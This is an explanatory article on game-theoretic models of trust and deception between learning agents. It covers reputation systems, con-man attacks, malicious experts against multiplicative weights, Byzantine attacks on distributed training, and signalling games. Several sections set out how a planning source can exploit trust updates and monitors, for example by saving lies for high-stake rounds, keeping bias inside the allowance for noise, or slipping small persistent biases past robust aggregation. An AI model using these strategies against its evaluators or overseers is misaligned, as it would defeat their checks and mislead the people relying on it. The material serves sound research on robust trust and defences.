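# Game-theoretic models of trust and deception between learning agents

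## Trust weights and the sources that plan against them

Game-theoretic models of trust and deception describe what happens when one agent relies on reports from another whose aims may differ from its own, and both adjust their behaviour with experience. The agents may be people, firms, sensors or computer programs. Economists, computer scientists and security engineers have all built such models, often to work out how far to rely on a source with a good record when the source knows that the record matters.

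Suppose a collector buys old cameras from one seller through an online marketplace. She cannot inspect a camera before paying, so she relies on the seller's description and finds out whether it was accurate when the parcel arrives. She is the *learner*, the agent that receives reports, decides how far to rely on them and then revises that reliance. The seller is the *source*. She keeps a *trust weight* for the seller, a number between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, she bids nearly full price for a camera described as "in working order", and when it is close to 0, she bids little more than scrap value. The rule she uses to change the weight after each parcel is a *trust update*. Her loss if she acts on a false description is the *stake*, perhaps 20 dollars for a box camera and 5,000 for a rare Leica.

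An *attacker* is a source whose aims conflict with the learner's and who takes her trust update into account when choosing his behaviour. For example, a seller might describe cheap cameras accurately for a year, watch the bids rise, and then list a broken Leica as working. Many sellers who send a broken camera are not attackers and have simply missed the fault. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a real attack in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale fell through just before purchase.

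The trust weight and the stake are separate quantities. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) illustrates the difference with a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire. The estimate of the rope's strength is the same in both cases, and only the consequences of relying on it differ. Jøsang calls the estimate reliability trust and the willingness to depend on the rope decision trust. A trust weight usually measures only reliability trust. If the update also ignores stakes, an accurate listing for a 20-dollar camera raises the seller's trust weight as much as one for the Leica.

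### Three trust updates

The simplest update counts. Let r be the number of honest reports so far and s the number of dishonest ones. The expected trust is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail derive this from standard statistics. If each report is honest with some unknown but constant probability, and every value of that probability is equally plausible at the start, then the fraction above is the average of the possible values, weighted by how plausible each is after the evidence. A new seller starts at 1/2. After seven accurate descriptions and one false one, he scores 8/10, or 0.8. Another accurate description would raise his score to 9/11, about 0.82, and a false one would lower it to 8/11, about 0.73. Each new description changes the score less as the record grows. A seller with 79 accurate descriptions and 19 false ones also scores 0.8, but another false one would lower his score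 by less than 0.01.

Jøsang and Ismail offer two adjustments. A forgetting factor shrinks old counts each time new feedback arrives, and a weight can make high-value transactions count for more, so that a string of trivial sales does not dominate the rating.

An *exponentially weighted moving average* has forgetting built in. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, use it for AI agents that negotiate with the same counterparts again and again. After each negotiation an agent gives every counterpart a score z between 0 and 1 and computes

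new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × z

where λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the past persists. With λ = 0.9 and old trust of 0.8, a perfect score gives 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, and a score of zero gives 0.72. The step is the same whether the source has been around for eight rounds or eight hundred. The technique comes from industrial quality control: according to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced it in 1959, and its use is to catch shifts in the average of a process quickly. A lathe drifts out of tolerance regardless of what the chart shows. A seller may not.

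*Multiplicative weights* compare several sources with one another. Suppose the buyer also consults an independent appraiser. Both begin with a weight of 1. Whenever a source turns out wrong, she applies the rule

new weight = (1 − η) × old weight

and she leaves the weight of a correct source alone. The constant η, at most 1/2 in the version that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) present in their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, fixes the severity of the penalty. What counts in her decision is each source's share of the total. Say the seller's weight is 1 and the appraiser's is 0.25, so that the seller's share is 0.8. If η is 1/2 and the seller lies while the appraiser is right, the seller's weight drops to 0.5 and his share to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious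 Expert*, point out a consequence for the two-source case: shares move only when the sources disagree. The seller gains nothing by honesty on a day when the appraiser is right too, and a lie costs him nothing on a day when the appraiser is also wrong.

Whatever the formula, a source that accumulates more weight has more influence over the decision. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten AI agents that debate a geometry problem and then vote. Seven submit the right answer, and three malicious agents all submit the same wrong one. The wrong answer wins if those three have accumulated more weight than the other seven combined.

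### Allowing for error

Each of these updates allows for mistakes by the source, usually with a *static uncertainty term*. This quantity represents the source's unreliability as a random process that does not depend on how much the learner trusts the source.

The simplest assumption a learner can make about a source is that its error rate is fixed. This holds exactly for the honest expert in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020), who is right with probability μ in every round, whatever has happened before. If μ is 0.8, the learner should plan for one error in five predictions.

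Noise variance plays the same role for measurements. An engineer might average the readings of two thermometers whose errors are independent and unbiased, with variances of 1 and 4. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, minimise the expected squared error. This calculation depends on the noisier thermometer's variance staying the same whatever its weight.

Count-based trust has a subtler version. Subjective logic, a calculus for opinions held on limited evidence, splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the formulas in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) and the usual constant of 2, the uncertainty after r honest and s dishonest reports is

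2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty value starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 after eight camera sales and to 0.02 after 98. It measures doubt about the seller's honesty rate, on the assumption that this rate is constant. A year of honest small sales therefore reduces it by the same amount whether or not the seller is planning a fraud.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, call the count-based model static because it assumes that a source's probability of behaving well never changes, and they examine how forgetting old evidence affects its estimates. After five good outcomes and then a bad one, plain counting still puts the chance of another good outcome at 0.75. If the learner halves the weight of old evidence at every step, the estimate falls to about 0.5. Their preferred benchmark is a hidden Markov model, in which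 the source switches between unseen states, each with its own success rate. In one illustration, a well-behaved source has a 1 per cent chance per step of entering a state where it fails 95 per cent of the time.

That better describes a machine that breaks down, or a person who has bad weeks. It is still a static uncertainty term, since the 1 per cent stays the same whether the learner's trust is low or high. The seller with the dead Leica cheats precisely when trust is high. Ge and Zhu (2024), in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, make the same criticism of computer security models, which often treat trust as a random, external quantity that the system only has to estimate, although attackers can forge and manipulate it.

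### The attacker's problem

From the attacker's side, a trust update is a set of rules for a game he can plan. The trust weight is the *state*, the summary of the past that affects what he can gain from now on. Honesty and lying are the *actions*. Each action brings a gain now and moves the state, and he wants the largest total gain over the rounds that remain. Write V(n, w) for the most he can expect to gain with n rounds left and a trust weight of w, G(w, a) for his expected gain this round from action a, and w′ for the weight that the trust update produces afterwards. Then

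V(n, w) = the larger, over a = honest and a = lie, of G(w, a) + E[V(n − 1, w′)]

with V(0, w) = 0, because trust is worthless to him once the game is over. The symbol E stands for an average over whatever is left to chance, such as the appraiser's errors. This is a *Bellman equation*, the basic tool of planning over time. In words: the value of the present position is the gain from the better action now plus the value of the position to which that action leads. The attacker solves it backwards from the last round. If stakes vary, G varies with the round as well. With count-based trust the state has to be the pair (r, s), since a weight of 0.8 built on eight sales moves further than one built on 98.

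A two-sale example shows how a seller can plan against a buyer's trust weights. Suppose the buyer sets the weight by counting honest and false reports, and a new seller starts at 1/2. A lie earns the seller the stake multiplied by his current weight, and honesty earns nothing extra. He always lies in the last sale, whatever his weight. If he also lies in the first, he earns half the first stake and his weight falls to 1/3. If he is honest in the first, his weight rises to 2/3. When both stakes are 100 dollars, lying twice earns about 83 dollars and lying only in the second sale earns 67, so he lies in both. When the second stake is 1,000 dollars, the totals are 383 and 667, so he is honest first. He gains by being honest first whenever the second stake is more than one and a half times the first. A fixed error rate cannot reproduce this behaviour, because the chance of a lie depends on the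 stakes ahead and on how the buyer's rule responds to an honest report.

Bayraktar and colleagues analyze the same problem for multiplicative weights with one honest and one malicious expert. Outcomes are 0 or 1, the learner predicts the weighted average of the two reports, and the malicious expert gains whatever the learner loses, measured as the distance between prediction and outcome. If w is the malicious expert's share of the weight and μ is the probability that the honest expert is right, a lie gains the malicious expert 1 − μ + μw on average and the truth gains him (1 − μ)(1 − w). With w at 0.5 and μ at 0.8, he gains 0.6 by lying and 0.1 by telling the truth. But lying can reduce what he gains from later lies, because his share falls whenever the honest expert is right, which happens with probability 0.8. Telling the truth would instead raise his share with probability 0.2.

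This attacker's knowledge includes the update rule, the true outcome in each round and the honest expert's accuracy. Etesami and colleagues argue that the attacker can learn the honest expert's accuracy by watching. They take the rule as given and ask how much damage an expert can do to it, which they describe as the reverse of the usual research problem of finding a good rule for a given set of experts.

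### Terms from game theory

The Bellman equation holds the learner's rule fixed. If the learner also reasons about the source, we need a few more terms. A player's *type* is its private characteristics, such as whether a seller is honest or opportunistic. A *commitment type* always plays the same strategy, such as telling the truth.

A *belief* is the probability that a player assigns to what it cannot see. Unlike a count-based trust weight, it takes into account how each type of seller would behave. Suppose the buyer thinks an honest type and an opportunist are equally likely. If opportunists lie half the time, one accurate description raises her belief in honesty from 1/2 to 2/3, which matches the count-based weight. But if opportunists are always accurate about cheap cameras, an accurate description of one gives her no evidence about the seller's type, so her belief should stay at 1/2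 even though the count-based weight still rises to 2/3.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given its belief about what the others will do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. When types are hidden, beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. Suppose an accurate sale gives the buyer and the seller 1 each, a fraudulent sale gives the buyer −1 and the seller 2, and no sale gives both 0. In a single encounter, the seller does better by cheating whenever the buyer buys. The buyer can work this out, so in equilibrium she does not buy, and both get 0.

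The seller would earn more if he could commit to a strategy. The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can earn by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, and having the other player best respond to it. If the seller could credibly promise to be accurate just over half the time, the buyer would still gain from buying, and he would average almost 1.5 per sale, more than the 1 he gets from complete honesty. Against some learners, a source can earn more than the Stackelberg value by first shaping their expectations and then betraying them. The *deception bonus* is the amount earned above that value.

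*Regret* measures how much worse the learner did than if it had played the best single action throughout, against the same sequence of opposing moves. Arora and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret for a learner that picks a source at random in proportion to its weight. With two sources, η at 0.1 and ten mistakes by the better source, the learner should expect at most about 18 mistakes, a regret of about 8. The limit holds even if an adversary sets the outcomes with full knowledge of the weights. But a seller may behave differently toward a warier buyer, and ordinary regret doesn't account for this because it holds the opposing moves fixed. Some researchers use *policy regret* instead for this reason.

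Three frameworks address different parts of the attacker's problem. Signalling games model a single report. The source knows its type but the learner does not, and the analysis determines what the report can convey once both sides allow for the temptation to lie. Repeated games with incomplete information add future interactions. The state is now the learner's belief instead of the trust weight. The source weighs a gain today against the reputation it will need later, and the learner anticipates that calculation. Adversarial bandit models, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the result of the option it chose, assume nothing about the source's aims or type. They start from the learner's update and are used to work out how much the learner can lose against the worst possible opposing moves.

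## How a planning source exploits a fixed allowance for error

Suppose the camera seller has accurately described 98 cameras worth about 20 dollars each. The buyer's count-based trust weight is now 99/100, and the uncertainty term has fallen to 0.02. The seller then lists a broken Leica as working, with a stake of 5,000 dollars. If a lie earns him the stake multiplied by the trust weight, as in the two-sale example, he gains 4,950 dollars. On his first day, when the weight was 1/2, the same lie would have earned him 2,500 dollars.

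When the parcel arrives, the buyer records one false report. Her trust weight drops to 99/101, or about 0.98. The uncertainty term also shrinks very slightly, as it does with every report, honest or not. If she relied on these numbers alone, the seller would earn another 4,900 dollars from a second broken Leica.

Her count is accurate, since only 1 per cent of his descriptions were false. But it doesn't measure value, and the Leica made up about 72 per cent of the total value of the cameras he listed.

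The seller can also work out how many honest reports he needs to make up for each lie. One lie and k honest reports add k to the top of the fraction and k + 1 to the bottom, so a weight of T stays the same when k/(k + 1) = T. He therefore needs T/(1 − T) honest reports for each lie, all of which can be about box cameras. That means four reports to hold a weight of 0.8, nine for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

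### The con-man attack

A natural response is to make the penalty for a lie much larger than the reward for honesty. Yu and Singh proposed a rule in 2000 that allows this. Salehi-Abari and White tested the rule in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009) against what they call the con-man attack, in which the source is honest a fixed number of times, lies once, and then repeats the cycle.

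Trust in this rule, written T, runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. Salehi-Abari and White set the gain for honesty at 0.05 and the penalty for a lie at 0.5. While trust is above 0.5, the updates are

after an honest report: new T = T + 0.05 × (1 − T)

after a lie: new T = (T − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

An honest report multiplies the gap to full trust, 1 − T, by 0.95, and a lie doubles it. If a source has trust of 0.9, a lie widens its gap from 0.1 to 0.2. After 13 honest reports the gap is about 0.103, and after 14 it is about 0.098, which is smaller than before the lie. A source that lies once after every 14 honest reports therefore gains trust over each cycle, even though the penalty is ten times the gain.

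For other settings, the gap returns to its old size after θ honest reports, where (1 − gain)^θ = 1 − penalty. Taking logarithms gives

θ = ln(1/(1 − penalty)) / ln(1/(1 − gain))

With a gain of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.5, θ is 13.5, so the source needs 14 honest rounds. A penalty of 0.9 raises the number to 45, and a penalty of 0.99 to 90, so a lie that widens the gap ten times as much requires only 45 more honest rounds. A harsher fixed penalty lengthens the cycle without ending it, and a seller who makes his ordinary profit on honest sales may not mind the wait.

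The formula above applies only to high trust, and the rule uses other formulas for lower and negative values. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White prove that the same θ is enough to return to any positive level of trust. They work through the separate cases in a technical report, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010).

Their 2009 simulations fit this threshold. In each run, one con-man interacted with one learner 400 times, lying once after every 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 honest acts. Under the Yu and Singh rule, only the con-men with at least 20 honest acts before each lie ended up trusted.

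Salehi-Abari and White also tried two models that give recent behaviour more weight. In the first, called Regret (no relation to the measure of regret in learning theory), a con-man who lied after every five honest acts settled at a trust of 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost exactly the average of five scores of +1 and one of −1. With 40 honest acts per lie, he reached 0.95. Regret therefore measured the con-man's behaviour correctly, but relying on the average was dangerous when the next transaction was large. The second model, FIRE, uses exponential forgetting, so it reacts more sharply to a lie. The five-act con-man still stayed between 0.56 and 0.73, and con-men with longer cycles never fell below 0.67.

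Salehi-Abari and White prove that the con-man can exploit the Yu and Singh rule and FIRE indefinitely if he knows their settings. He doesn't need to know the settings for Regret and count-based trust, because he can choose the trust level he wants to maintain and work out the cycle from that, as with the T/(1 − T) rule for the camera seller.

Fixed rates are still in use. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. Each device has a reputation of at most 1. The server multiplies this reputation by a penalty rate below 1 after a bad round and by a recovery rate slightly above 1 after a good one. If the penalty rate were 0.5 and the recovery rate 1.05, a device could make up for one bad round with 15 good ones.

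### Making the penalty grow

Salehi-Abari and White fix this by adjusting the gain and the penalty. After each lie, the learner multiplies the gain by (1 − penalty) and moves the penalty part of the way towards 1. In the 2009 version, the gain recovers slowly while the source behaves honestly, but the penalty never decreases.

The con-man then ended with low trust at every cycle length they tried, although longer cycles took longer to detect. For the version they analysed in 2010, they proved that each cycle must be longer than the last. Suppose the gain starts at 0.05, the penalty starts at 0.5, and each lie moves the penalty a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. By the formula above, the con-man needs about 32 honest acts to make up for his first lie, 80 for his second and 221 for his third.

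This stops indefinite cycling, but it also harms honest sources that make mistakes. A seller who overlooks a fault in one camera out of 21 has the same record, on average, as a con-man who lies after every 20 honest sales. Since the rule uses only the sequence of good and bad outcomes, the learner will eventually distrust both. After 400 interactions with the 20-act con-man, the penalty had risen to at least 0.998 and the gain had fallen to 0.00005 or less, so the learner had almost no capacity left to forgive. The simulations did not include an honest source with occasional faults, so they don't show how often the repair would drive such a source away.

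The first large fraud also remains possible. Salehi-Abari and White say they aim to catch repeated fraud, not to identify a con-man before he strikes. A seller who can earn enough for the year from one fraudulent Leica sale has little reason to care how many box cameras he would have to sell before he could try another.

### Cheating in a simulated marketplace

The con-man has one victim and one identity. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) let cheaters operate across a whole market and measured whether cheating was more profitable than honest trade.

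Kerr and Cohen's simulated market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and 100 buyers who each needed up to five products a day. There were 750 sellers: 250 honest, 250 who cheated at random in half their sales, and 250 who followed the attack under test. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and an honest seller kept 25 per cent of it as profit. A seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price, so one dishonest sale earned as much as four honest ones at the same price. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them 14 days after paying. Kerr and Cohen made conditions easy for the trust systems by having buyers always report truthfully and, in systems that used buyers' reports, letting every buyer see all of them.

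They tested five systems:

- Tran and Cohen's system, in which each buyer learns only from her own purchases.
- The Beta Reputation System, the count-based rule of Jøsang and Ismail, with all buyers' reports pooled.
- TRAVOS, a relative of Beta in which a buyer turns to other people's reports only when she has too little experience of her own.
- A later model by Yu and Singh, which keeps evidence of honesty, evidence of dishonesty and lack of evidence apart. It is not the rule with the gain and penalty.
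- Basic Trunits, in which a seller needs enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale. The market operator holds the units until the buyer reports, and the seller loses them if he cheated.

Kerr and Cohen based attacks on several known weaknesses. *Reputation lag* is the delay between a fraud and the damage to the seller's reputation. Their attacker was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then opened new accounts. *Value imbalance* is the camera seller's method of offsetting dishonest large sales with honest small ones. The attacker in this test kept his ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a set minimum. *Re-entry* means dropping a bad reputation by opening a new account, and here the attacker cheated from the first day on every account. *Proliferation*, which they discovered during the work, means offering the same product through many accounts to crowd out competitors.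 These sellers delivered everything they sold but still took business from sellers with one account.

The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A seller who cares only about money should choose the attack when the figure is above 100.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
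|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |

Random cheating is the only case in the table that a fixed error rate describes, and four of the five systems made it unprofitable. Researchers often test trust systems against this kind of cheater, which may explain why the systems had looked safe. With value imbalance, cheating was more profitable than honesty against three of those four systems: Beta, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh. It was not more profitable against Basic Trunits, where a small sale earns few trust units and a large one requires many, so a seller could not go straight from selling 98 box cameras to selling a Leica.

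TRAVOS did much worse than Beta here, although their arithmetic is similar. Kerr and Cohen suggest that an experienced TRAVOS buyer ignores warnings from others, so she has to discover that a seller has changed through her own dealings.

Weighting by stake did not protect Basic Trunits from re-entry, because each new account came with some free trust units. Tran and Cohen's buyers fared worst under this attack because they preferred an unknown seller to one who had cheated them, and re-entry kept supplying new ones.

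A seller can also cheat just before leaving the market (*exit*). He no longer needs his reputation, so a later penalty cannot deter him. Kerr and Cohen list this among the weaknesses of most systems, though they did not run it as a separate attack.

In a further test, hiding which trust system the buyers used did not stop attackers from profiting. Each attacker ran every attack except proliferation at once, on separate accounts, and let the unsuccessful accounts go idle. Attackers earned between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers.

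These multiples depend on the set-up, in which two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest and new accounts cost nothing. Each figure also comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen say that runs differed little. But they guessed the lengths of the honest and dishonest periods without tuning them, so a more careful attacker might have earned more.

### Hiding inside the noise

In all these cases the buyer finds out afterwards that the seller lied. A source can also tell lies too small to distinguish from ordinary error. The learner's allowance for noise then protects the source, because the learner already tolerates errors of that size.

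A recent theorem seems to put a limit on this. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses actions and receives ratings of them from several evaluators, some of whom may be biased. Now and then it can compare the ratings with an independent check, such as a safety rule. It then updates each evaluator's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × |rating − check|)

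and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. This is a form of multiplicative weights, with η again setting the severity of the penalty. In their main tests the learner makes this comparison on about 10 per cent of steps.

According to the theorem, an adversary who wants to keep his influence must hold his average bias to at most twice the noise level. Let the noise level σ be the average distance between the check and the true value, and let the bias δ be the average distance between the adversary's rating and the true value. An evaluator who reports the true value exactly is σ away from the check on average, while the adversary is at least δ − σ away. To lose no weight relative to that evaluator, the adversary must be at most σ away from the check on average. So δ − σ ≤ σ, which gives δ ≤ 2σ.

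This limit applies to an average over rounds, but the learner's losses depend on which rounds contain the lies. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that an adversary who stays within the limit is barely adversarial, which doesn't follow.

If ratings run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the limit on average bias is 0.2. Suppose an adversary tells the truth in 99 rounds out of 100 and lies by the full 1 point in the remaining round, which holds most of the value because its stake is a thousand times larger than usual. His average bias is 0.01, a twentieth of the limit, so the theorem does not rule him out.

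The weight update does penalize him, but slowly. With η at 0.5, a setting from their tests, each lie the learner checks multiplies his weight relative to a truthful evaluator's by about 0.64. Since the learner checks only one lie in ten, he can expect to tell about 15 lies, over some 1,500 rounds, before his relative weight halves. The update has no term for the stake, so a lie lowers his relative weight by the same factor whether the round is trivial or critical. A learner that checked every high-stake round would be much harder to exploit in this way.

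Ghasemi and Crowley did test adversaries who adapt, and these reduced their bias almost to zero as the learner's trust in them fell. But they aimed to maximise their own weight, and telling the truth is a good way to do that. An adversary who wants to cause damage would give up some weight for a lie that did enough harm. Ghasemi and Crowley's other experiments are better evidence for the method, though against a simpler opponent. In one, 80 per cent of evaluators rated a step into lava at −1 when its true value was −50, and the learner used its checks to identify them even though they were the majority.

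The proof also assumes that truthful evaluators make no errors. Suppose instead that an honest rating and the check have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Honest ratings are then about 1.13 away from the check on average. An adversary who knows the true value can report it plus a constant 0.9, with no random error, and his average distance is about 1.10. He can therefore maintain a bias of almost one standard deviation indefinitely without losing weight to the honest evaluators. If he adds the bias only to ratings of the action he favours, he can tip every close decision towards it.

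### Small biases that add up

A small bias matters more when the learner's decisions build on one another, because a constant bias accumulates while independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose each report has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 0.1 in the same direction every time. After 100 reports, the attacker's additions sum to 10, about the same as the typical sum of the random errors. After 10,000 reports, they sum to 1,000, while the random errors typically sum to about 100.

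Engineers encountered this problem in distributed training of machine learning models. A server sends the current model to many workers. Each worker uses a small batch of data to compute a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and the server updates the model using the average of the gradients. A single malicious worker can ruin the average by sending an enormous value. Researchers therefore replaced the average with *robust* rules, such as taking the median of each parameter's values or discarding the extremes. These rules limit what a malicious minority can do in one round.

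Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain how attackers get around defenses with a *time-coupled* attack. Honest gradients vary because each is computed from a different small batch of data. Attackers send values that are slightly wrong but within this spread, and push in the same direction round after round. No single message looks suspicious, but the errors accumulate in the model.

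They prove that the weakness affects any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the names on the messages in every round. For any such method there are training problems on which it remains at a distance from the best solution, however long training continues. The remaining error is at least proportional to

(share of attackers) × (variance of honest gradients) / (curvature of the loss)

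where curvature measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The median and most other popular robust rules belong to this group because they treat each round separately.

The proposed remedy is for the server to receive a running average of each worker's gradients, known as *momentum*. The formula is the same as for the moving average of trust in negotiations, with β in place of λ, but it averages the reports themselves instead of their scores. With β at 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients, which shrinks the spread among honest workers to about a tenth but leaves the attackers' constant bias unchanged. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations, too small to detect in a single round, becomes about three times the honest spread, and a robust rule can then limit its effect.

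Karimireddy and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier on 25 workers, 5 of them malicious in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried, and it worked best with *centered clipping*, in which the server shortens any message that is too far from the previous round's result. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack in which malicious workers get past the clipping by using the momentum that the server broadcasts.

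Later work shows that momentum removes only part of the error that attackers can exploit. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that it removes the part due to random variation in the gradients. Another part comes from lasting differences between honest workers whose data differ, and they prove that this part is unavoidable for the methods they study. In their experiments with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious, momentum helped throughout, but a gap remained between these methods and training on the honest workers alone. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) likewise warns that the running averages of honest workers with different data drift apart, which can weaken or break the robust rule.

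The camera buyer has the same difficulty if she consults several appraisers. With a long record, she can separate an appraiser's random mistakes from a consistent tendency to overvalue one brand, but she can't tell from it whether that tendency comes from a bribe or an honest difference of opinion.

Using memory also requires knowing who sent each report. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be malicious in each round, their impossibility result applies to every method, including those that use history. They suggest registering participants in advance, the obvious defence against re-entry in a marketplace too. If the server contacts only some of the workers in each round, malicious ones may also form a majority of those it picks. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) keep the attackers in the minority by having the server include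 the last stored average of every absent worker. In their tests, with 20 per cent of workers malicious and only 10 per cent taking part in each round, this gave the best accuracy, while existing methods failed.

Some designers bring back trust weights. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) weight each device's update by a reputation based on how well the device performs, how statistically unusual it is and how it behaves over time. They tested the system with 100 devices against several attacks and reported up to 16 per cent more robustness than earlier defences. One of the attacks mixes an honest update with a small, persistent drift designed to escape notice in any single round. An attacker who planned against FLARE's reputation formula would be a harder test.

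### When a static term is adequate

A static uncertainty term models accidental faults well, such as a cracked lens that a seller could miss whatever his rating. Kerr and Cohen's random cheaters were dishonest, but their cheating didn't depend on how much they were trusted either. The count-based systems held these cheaters' profits to about 60 per cent of an honest seller's.

A fixed allowance for error can also be adequate when every round has the same stake. The share of false reports then equals the share of value lost, so the buyer can use the seller's average record to decide how much to pay. A con-man who lies once in every 15 sales costs her no more over time than a careless seller with the same error rate. Whether this cycle earns him more than lying at a steady rate depends on how she averages his record. Even with equal stakes, a seller who is about to leave can cheat in every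 sale for his last two weeks if no one notices for two weeks.

Finally, a fixed allowance for error may be enough if the source cannot see or affect its trust weight. The learner would have to set the weight in advance or base it on evidence that the source cannot influence. Keeping the formula secret isn't enough, since Kerr and Cohen's attackers made money without knowing which system they faced, and a seller can judge his standing from the bids he receives. A source that cannot affect its weight gains nothing by building up trust with honest reports. It may still lie more often when more money is involved, but the learner can allow for that with a separate error rate for each range of stakes.

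## Signalling games and deception in a single message

The buyers in these marketplaces adjusted their trust by formula, without considering what a seller would gain by lying. A buyer who considers the seller's incentives can discount a description before relying on it. Economists model her reasoning with a *signalling game*, which consists of one message and the decision that follows. They usually call the source the sender and the learner the receiver.

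Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, describe the order of play. First, chance picks the source's type. A type here can be any private information, such as whether a camera works, and both players know how likely each type is (the *prior*). The source sees its type and chooses a message. The learner then updates her belief with Bayes' rule:

belief in a type after a message = (prior of that type × how often that type sends the message) / (the same product, added up over all types)

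If no type ever sends a certain message, the rule does not apply, and she may hold any belief about the type of a sender who does. Finally, she chooses an action, and both players receive payoffs that depend on the type and the action. In some versions, sending the message also lowers the sender's payoff.

Economists classify equilibria by how much the message reveals about the sender's type. In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the learner can work out the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same message, so her belief stays at the prior. In a *partly pooling* equilibrium, the types send the same messages at different rates, so a message changes her belief but doesn't make her certain.

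### A seller who lies half the time

Suppose a stranger offers the collector a camera. He charges 250 dollars if he says it works and 50 dollars if he admits it is broken. A working camera is worth 350 dollars to her, and a broken one is worth 50 dollars for parts. At the higher price, she gains 100 dollars if the camera works and loses 200 dollars if it is broken. At the lower price, she breaks even on a broken camera. If she declines to buy, he keeps the camera, which is worth 150 dollars to him if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Half of all such cameras are broken, and each seller knows whether his works.

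The owner of a working camera always says that it works, because even an unsold one is worth more to him than 50 dollars. If all owners of broken cameras were honest, the buyer would believe every description, and any one of them could earn 250 dollars instead of 50 by lying. If they all lied, she would lose an average of 50 dollars per purchase and would stop buying, so they would do better to admit the fault. This rules out both a separating and a pooling equilibrium.

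What remains is partly pooling. The owner of a broken camera lies just often enough to leave the buyer indifferent between buying and declining:

rate of lying = (share of working cameras × buyer's gain) / (share of broken cameras × stake)

This gives (0.5 × 100) / (0.5 × 200), or one half. After hearing "working", the buyer puts the chance of a fault at 1/3, so her expected gain from buying is zero. She buys one time in five, since a lie then earns the seller an average of 0.2 × 250 = 50 dollars, the same as telling the truth. If she bought more often, he would always lie.

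The table shows how the rate changes with the prior and the stake.

| Share of cameras broken | Stake | Rate of lying about broken cameras | Buyer's response to "working" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $200 | 100% | Always buys |
| 50% | $200 | 50% | Buys one time in five |
| 75% | $200 | 17% | Buys one time in five |
| 50% | $400 | 25% | Buys one time in five |

In the first row, broken cameras are rare enough that she gains on average even if every owner says "working", so the equilibrium is pooling. In the last row, she needs the camera for a paid job and would lose another 200 dollars if it failed.

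How often this seller lies depends on the stake. When the stake is 400 dollars, one in five of his descriptions of a camera as working is false. At 200 dollars, one in three is false, so a buyer who still assumed one in five would be too trusting. The seller's own payoffs don't affect how often he lies. If a dealer offered him 100 dollars for broken cameras, he would still describe half of them as working, but the buyer would now take the risk two times in five.

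A higher stake makes this seller lie less because the buyer takes the stake into account and would stop buying if he lied more. The con-man was able to save his lies for expensive cameras because a trust weight earned on box cameras puts no such limit on a lie about a Leica.

### Lying and deceiving

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning the source believes to be false, so we can identify one from the words and the source's beliefs alone. A message is *deceptive* if it leaves the learner with beliefs further from the truth than another message the source could have sent would have.

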